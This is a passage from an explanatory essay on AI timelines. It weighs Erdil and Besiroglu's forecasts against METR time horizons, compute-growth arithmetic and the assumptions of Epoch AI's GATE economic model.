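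Epoch AI found a similar pattern in the speed of progress. It detected an acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and companies can easily apply reinforcement learning.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of 33 times would be only about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would trail the benchmark by a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the METR trend will be a poor guide to when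 AI can do whole jobs.

### The founders' own markers

In the Patel interview, Erdil thought AI would probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025. He and Patel did not settle on a success rate or on how much help the agent could have, so the prediction cannot be scored cleanly. Erdil gave it little weight because booking flights is a small part of anybody's job. Booking a flight is also a short task, so the prediction could not have tested the argument about long episodes.

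Besiroglu proposed a harder test, in which an AI downloads an arbitrary game from Steam, an online games shop, and plays it to the end. The game should be new enough that the model has seen no tutorials or discussion of it. He said success would substantially change his view. METR's results cannot settle whether AI can do this, because its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model could have a week-long horizon on those tasks and still fail to finish an unfamiliar game.

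He also said he would update his views "quite a lot" if OpenAI's revenue reached about $500 billion. He gave $100 billion perhaps a 40% chance and thought reaching it would be much weaker evidence. OpenAI's revenue has almost certainly not reached $500 billion, because it plans to spend only about $19 billion a year on computing for research and development, which would be very little for a company with that much revenue.

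### A three-day proof and everyday work

Two results from November 2026 show how uneven agents have become. Early that month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), from The Quantum Insider, reports that the company's research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. A proof-checking program has since certified it.

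Less than two weeks later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and have trouble identifying the main findings.

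The proof is hard to reconcile with the view that AI agents cannot stay on course for long. The Epoch result fits better with Erdil's opinion that agency consists of many abilities, some of which agents still lack. The clearest difference between the two cases is how the work is judged, since a computer can check every line of a proof, but people had to read and grade the reports.

Poor feedback also affects training, because rewarding good judgment is expensive if experts must assess each attempt, even when episodes are short. The problem is worse when results take months to appear, as with the choice of a research direction, and the argument about long episodes still applies in those cases.

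### Why long runs do not reveal how models were trained

A model can run for three days without having been trained on three-day episodes. It may have been trained on shorter problems and applied the skill to longer ones, as in the chaining experiments. The software around a model can also divide a long project among many agents, or save notes so that each agent only has to handle part of the work.

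METR's horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, so they don't show how long training episodes are either. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An agent five times faster would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours.

Companies may therefore have trained on long episodes despite the expense, or mostly on short ones, which would then have been enough for agents to reach week-long tasks. Either way, the cost of episodes has not kept agents from improving quickly at work that a program can check.

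Cost could still become important. When Patel interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu, reinforcement learning used only a small fraction of the computing power that went into a model, so companies could run longer episodes by giving it a larger share. Once it takes up most of the computing budget, longer episodes will require cheaper computation or a larger total supply of chips.

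## How higher training costs could turn into decades: compute growth and the GATE model

Whether long episodes delay capable agents by a few years or by decades depends on how fast companies can add computing power.

### From cost to delay

Suppose long episodes multiply the computing power (compute) needed to train a capable agent by k, while the available compute grows by a factor of g each year. The delay in years is then

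ln(k) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This formula is an illustration and does not come from Erdil or Besiroglu.

| Increase in compute needed (k) | Delay if compute grows 4-fold a year | Delay if compute grows 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 years | 7 years |
| 100 | 3.3 years | 14 years |
| 1,000 | 5 years | 21 years |

Recent growth has been closer to the faster rate. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that agent capacity was growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, companies would absorb a thousandfold increase in cost in four and a half years. Growth would fall to roughly the slower rate if companies stopped raising their spending and only the chips improved. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 27.5% a year.

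Higher training costs alone therefore would not cause a delay of decades. If compute grew fourfold a year, even a millionfold increase in the compute required would take only ten years to reach. To conclude that long episodes will delay progress by decades, one also needs a reason to expect compute to grow much more slowly than it has.

### How many capabilities are missing

Besiroglu told Patel that training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. He counted about three big new capabilities in that time: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning, which includes coding and mathematics. He and his colleagues had also studied the limits on energy and chip production, and concluded that compute might grow by another three or four orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip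 factories took up a sizable share of world output.

At one capability per three orders of magnitude of compute, that leaves room for one more. Besiroglu named three that might be missing: coherence over long horizons, agency, and full understanding of images and other media. The table below shows how much the number of missing capabilities matters, assuming that compute grows fourfold a year for three and a half orders of magnitude and 1.4-fold a year after that.

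| Capabilities still missing | Orders of magnitude needed | Years from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 23 |
| 3 | 9 | 43 |

Besiroglu's date of 2040 or 2041 falls between the first two rows. The number of missing capabilities has a much larger effect than the cost of an episode, since a second missing capability adds eighteen years while a tenfold increase in cost adds at most seven. But that number is very rough. It is based on three past examples, and someone who regards long-horizon coherence and agency as a single ability would remove a row from the table.

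### Erdil's two routes to 20 years

Erdil reached his estimate of about 20 years in two other ways, by extrapolating revenue and by comparing chips with brains.

To estimate revenue, he first worked out the value of remote work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The world economy is about four times as large as the US economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. He reduced this to $20 trillion because remote jobs are rarer in most other countries.

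Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially. But since early 2023 its growth had been linear, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace reaching the level would take centuries. Erdil rejected both projections and chose one in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings then take about 26 years instead of seven. His precedent was the revenue of internet companies, which doubled ten times in the 1990s but at most twice more since 2000, after inflation.

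The $20 trillion threshold is questionable. If AI does a job for a tenth of the wage, it could take over all remote work while generating far less revenue than remote workers earn now.

For the comparison with brains, Erdil assumed that AI would need at least as much compute to do remote work as the people who do it now. He puts a human brain at 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^25 for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21. That total would have to grow 2,500-fold to match humanity's brains and 25,000-fold to reach the level he expects in 20 years. The 25,000-fold increase works out to an average of about 66% a year and includes a rise in annual spending from about $100 billion to $10 trillion.

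Growth has since been much faster. If raw compute kept growing as fast as Epoch AI's measure of agent capacity, it would match all human brains about five years after the end of 2024 and reach Erdil's 20-year level in under seven. Raw compute and agent capacity are different measures, and spending cannot keep rising this quickly for long. But if growth slows only after a few more years like the last one, the date would still be considerably earlier.

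Erdil's revenue figures stop in early 2025. Until then, revenue had grown in proportion to the number of chips, at about $10,000 a year for each chip as powerful as Nvidia's H100. If that ratio still held, recent growth in capacity would put revenue ahead of even his exponential path. The ratio may not hold, since companies can build data centres long before customers pay for them.

### Whether better software could replace more chips

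Better algorithms have the same effect as more chips. Epoch AI assumes that software efficiency was improving by 70% a year in early 2025. If that continued while hardware grew 1.4-fold a year, a thousandfold increase in the compute needed for training would cause a delay of eight years instead of 21.

In a software-only singularity, the improvement would be far faster. AI systems would take over AI research and find ways to run more and better copies of themselves on nearly the same stock of chips, and those copies would speed up the research further. Erdil gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He admits that his arguments against this scenario "are not very strong".

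His main argument is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers would soon be waiting for the same chips. As evidence, Besiroglu told Patel that progress in AI software sped up at about the same time as growth in compute, and that most innovations come from organisations with many chips. He also said that several of the best-known innovations were ways of using more hardware, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

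Patel objected that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil answered that either input can be the bottleneck, so a company that wastes its chips may well lose to a better-run rival.

Patel's best reply was that researchers need chips only to run experiments. Besiroglu thought that running a model as capable as the original GPT-4 had become perhaps a hundred times cheaper. If training became cheaper in the same way, the same chips could run many more experiments, and AI researchers would ease their own chip shortage as they worked.

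Erdil's essay contains a possible answer to this. Many important innovations seem to work only at large scale, so small experiments may not find them. If each advance needs an experiment as large as the biggest training runs, better software helps much less.

There is little evidence on how much AI progress depends on compute, and nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has thirty times less of it. Patel cited a survey in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute. They said about a third as much as usual, which suggests that compute matters less than Erdil thinks. Erdil pointed out that a researcher in that position would still benefit from discoveries other people made with plenty of chips.

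The other half of Erdil's case, that research is hard to automate, looks weaker after the AI proofs of 2026, although agents still did poorly on Epoch's research tasks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model in which AI never takes over all of the research, and the part left to people limits its speed. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly, research goes 1/(1 − f) times faster, so it goes ten times faster when AI does 90% of the work. The author spent only about 15 hours on the model, but its date is more than a decade earlier than Erdil's.

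### How GATE works

The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, combines these questions in one calculation. Epoch AI released it in March 2025, a month before the Patel interview. Erdil started the project and built the first prototype, and Besiroglu coordinated the work. The technical paper, *GATE* by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), describes a five-step loop.

1. Investment buys effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency:

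   C = Q × S

   Expanding the supply of chips quickly costs disproportionately more, and 30% of the stock wears out each year. Research improves chips and software, but each gain makes the next one harder. For software, the growth rate is

   θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

   where I is research spending and θ, φ and λ are constants. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling the spending raises the growth rate by only about 10%.

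2. Training raises the share of tasks that AI can do:

   share = 10% + 90% × (log C_T − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start)

C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for models that think longer when they run. AI can do 10% of tasks below C_start, which is about 10^30.6 operations by default, and all of them at C_full, which is 10^36.5 operations. Each order of magnitude in between adds about 15 percentage points.

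3. Compute left over from training runs the models as "digital workers". Their number on each task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person, which ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks to 10^24 for the hardest.

4. Human and digital workers produce output together with ordinary capital, such as factories:

   Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

A is a constant, K is capital and L is effective labour. L combines all tasks so that scarce ones limit the total. If AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all tasks and people stayed in their old jobs, L would rise only about threefold.

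5. An imaginary planner divides the output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI, so as to maximise people's welfare over the long run. The money for AI starts the loop again.

The 10^36.5 figure comes from a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra used the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute AI would require. It is almost eleven orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the start of 2025, and the paper allows values from 10^33 to 10^41.

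Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the post appeared. In the model, economic growth reaches 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year while automation spreads. Even with modest returns to research, the world economy can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

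### Where long episodes would enter GATE

GATE has no variable for the length of a training episode, so including the cost of longer episodes would require changing one of these parameters.

| Parameter | Default | Range | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 | Every further stage of automation needs a larger training run |
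| Share of the remaining orders of magnitude over which automation rises | 55% | 40% to 80% | Automation starts sooner but climbs more slowly |
| Compute a year to match a person on the hardest tasks | 10^24 | 10^22 to 10^26 | The same chips run fewer digital workers |

The most direct parameter to change is the training requirement, C_full. If long episodes made it a thousand times larger, it would rise to 10^39.5, which is still within the paper's range. A training run that automated 55% of tasks under the default settings would then automate only 29%. This overstates the effect, because it also raises the compute needed to learn short tasks. The delay would depend on how fast the planner expands compute, as in the formula above.

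In GATE, companies can also make up for too little training by running their models longer. By default, a model trained with a tenth of the compute that a task requires can still do it, at a hundred times the usual running cost. This works until training compute falls to about 1/300 of what the task requires. Costly episodes could therefore lead to agents that exist but are too expensive for most jobs. Erdil similarly expects agents to become slower and more expensive as their tasks get harder.

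None of GATE's parameters can represent the time an episode takes. In the model, twice as many chips do twice as much work, but doubling the chips cannot make a 24-hour episode finish in 12 hours. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that *GATE* leaves out such sequential steps. They also warn that its results could be too optimistic because it leaves out the cost of producing data. In his April essay, Erdil lists real-world data among the bottlenecks that make him doubt a software-only singularity, so the model omits a constraint that matters to his own forecast.

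### Why GATE is faster than Erdil's forecast

Potlogea and Ho (2025) returned to GATE in *AI and explosive growth redux*, three months after the model's release. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. That growth rate corresponds to AI being able to do roughly 30% of all tasks, so full automation probably arrives well before Erdil's date of about 2045. GATE also covers physical work, which should make full automation take longer than automating remote work alone.

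Most of the gap seems to come from investment. GATE's planner knows from the start that every task will eventually be automatable, so it puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025. Erdil called $10 trillion a year generous for 20 years later. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that the major AI firms spent $200 billion in 2024. Erdil extrapolates from what investors do, whereas GATE calculates what they should do if they were certain of the outcome.

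Epoch AI does not present GATE's results as forecasts, and Potlogea and Ho thought the 23% extremely unlikely to prove correct. They tested three brakes:

- AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it.
- Investors think there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks.
- Workers cannot move from automated tasks to others.

With all three, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% around full automation. The first two together cut investment in the opening year from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level. Potlogea and Ho could not say which missing factor explains the difference. They concluded that people should be optimistic about AI and growth, but only moderately confident.

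GATE cannot settle the dispute over a software-only singularity either. Potlogea and Ho explain that in GATE, software can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000%. In the usual scenario of a software-only singularity, AI improves rapidly while the rest of the economy hardly changes.

In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called the model an impressive achievement. He especially liked its distinction between better software, which improves every existing chip, and better hardware, which improves only new ones. Greenblatt, who also reviewed it, thought it did better than earlier models at showing how AI revenue pays for more chip factories.

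Golub mainly criticised the model for using a single fixed number to describe how far human and AI labour depend on each other. AI that does routine work may at first make experienced staff more valuable and later replace them, and he thought this could change the model's predictions considerably. He also wanted to see how taxes and subsidies would affect investment, and questioned whether companies do too little AI research, since they don't bear all of its risks.

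Golub's most relevant doubt for the argument about long episodes is about the trade-off between training and running costs. In GATE, more training makes difficult tasks cheaper to run, but Golub noted that the largest models usually charge the most per token. A larger model might still be cheaper overall if it solved a problem in fewer steps, and he asked for an explicit account of when that happens. Without one, GATE is of little use for judging whether companies would recover the cost of long training episodes through cheaper agents.
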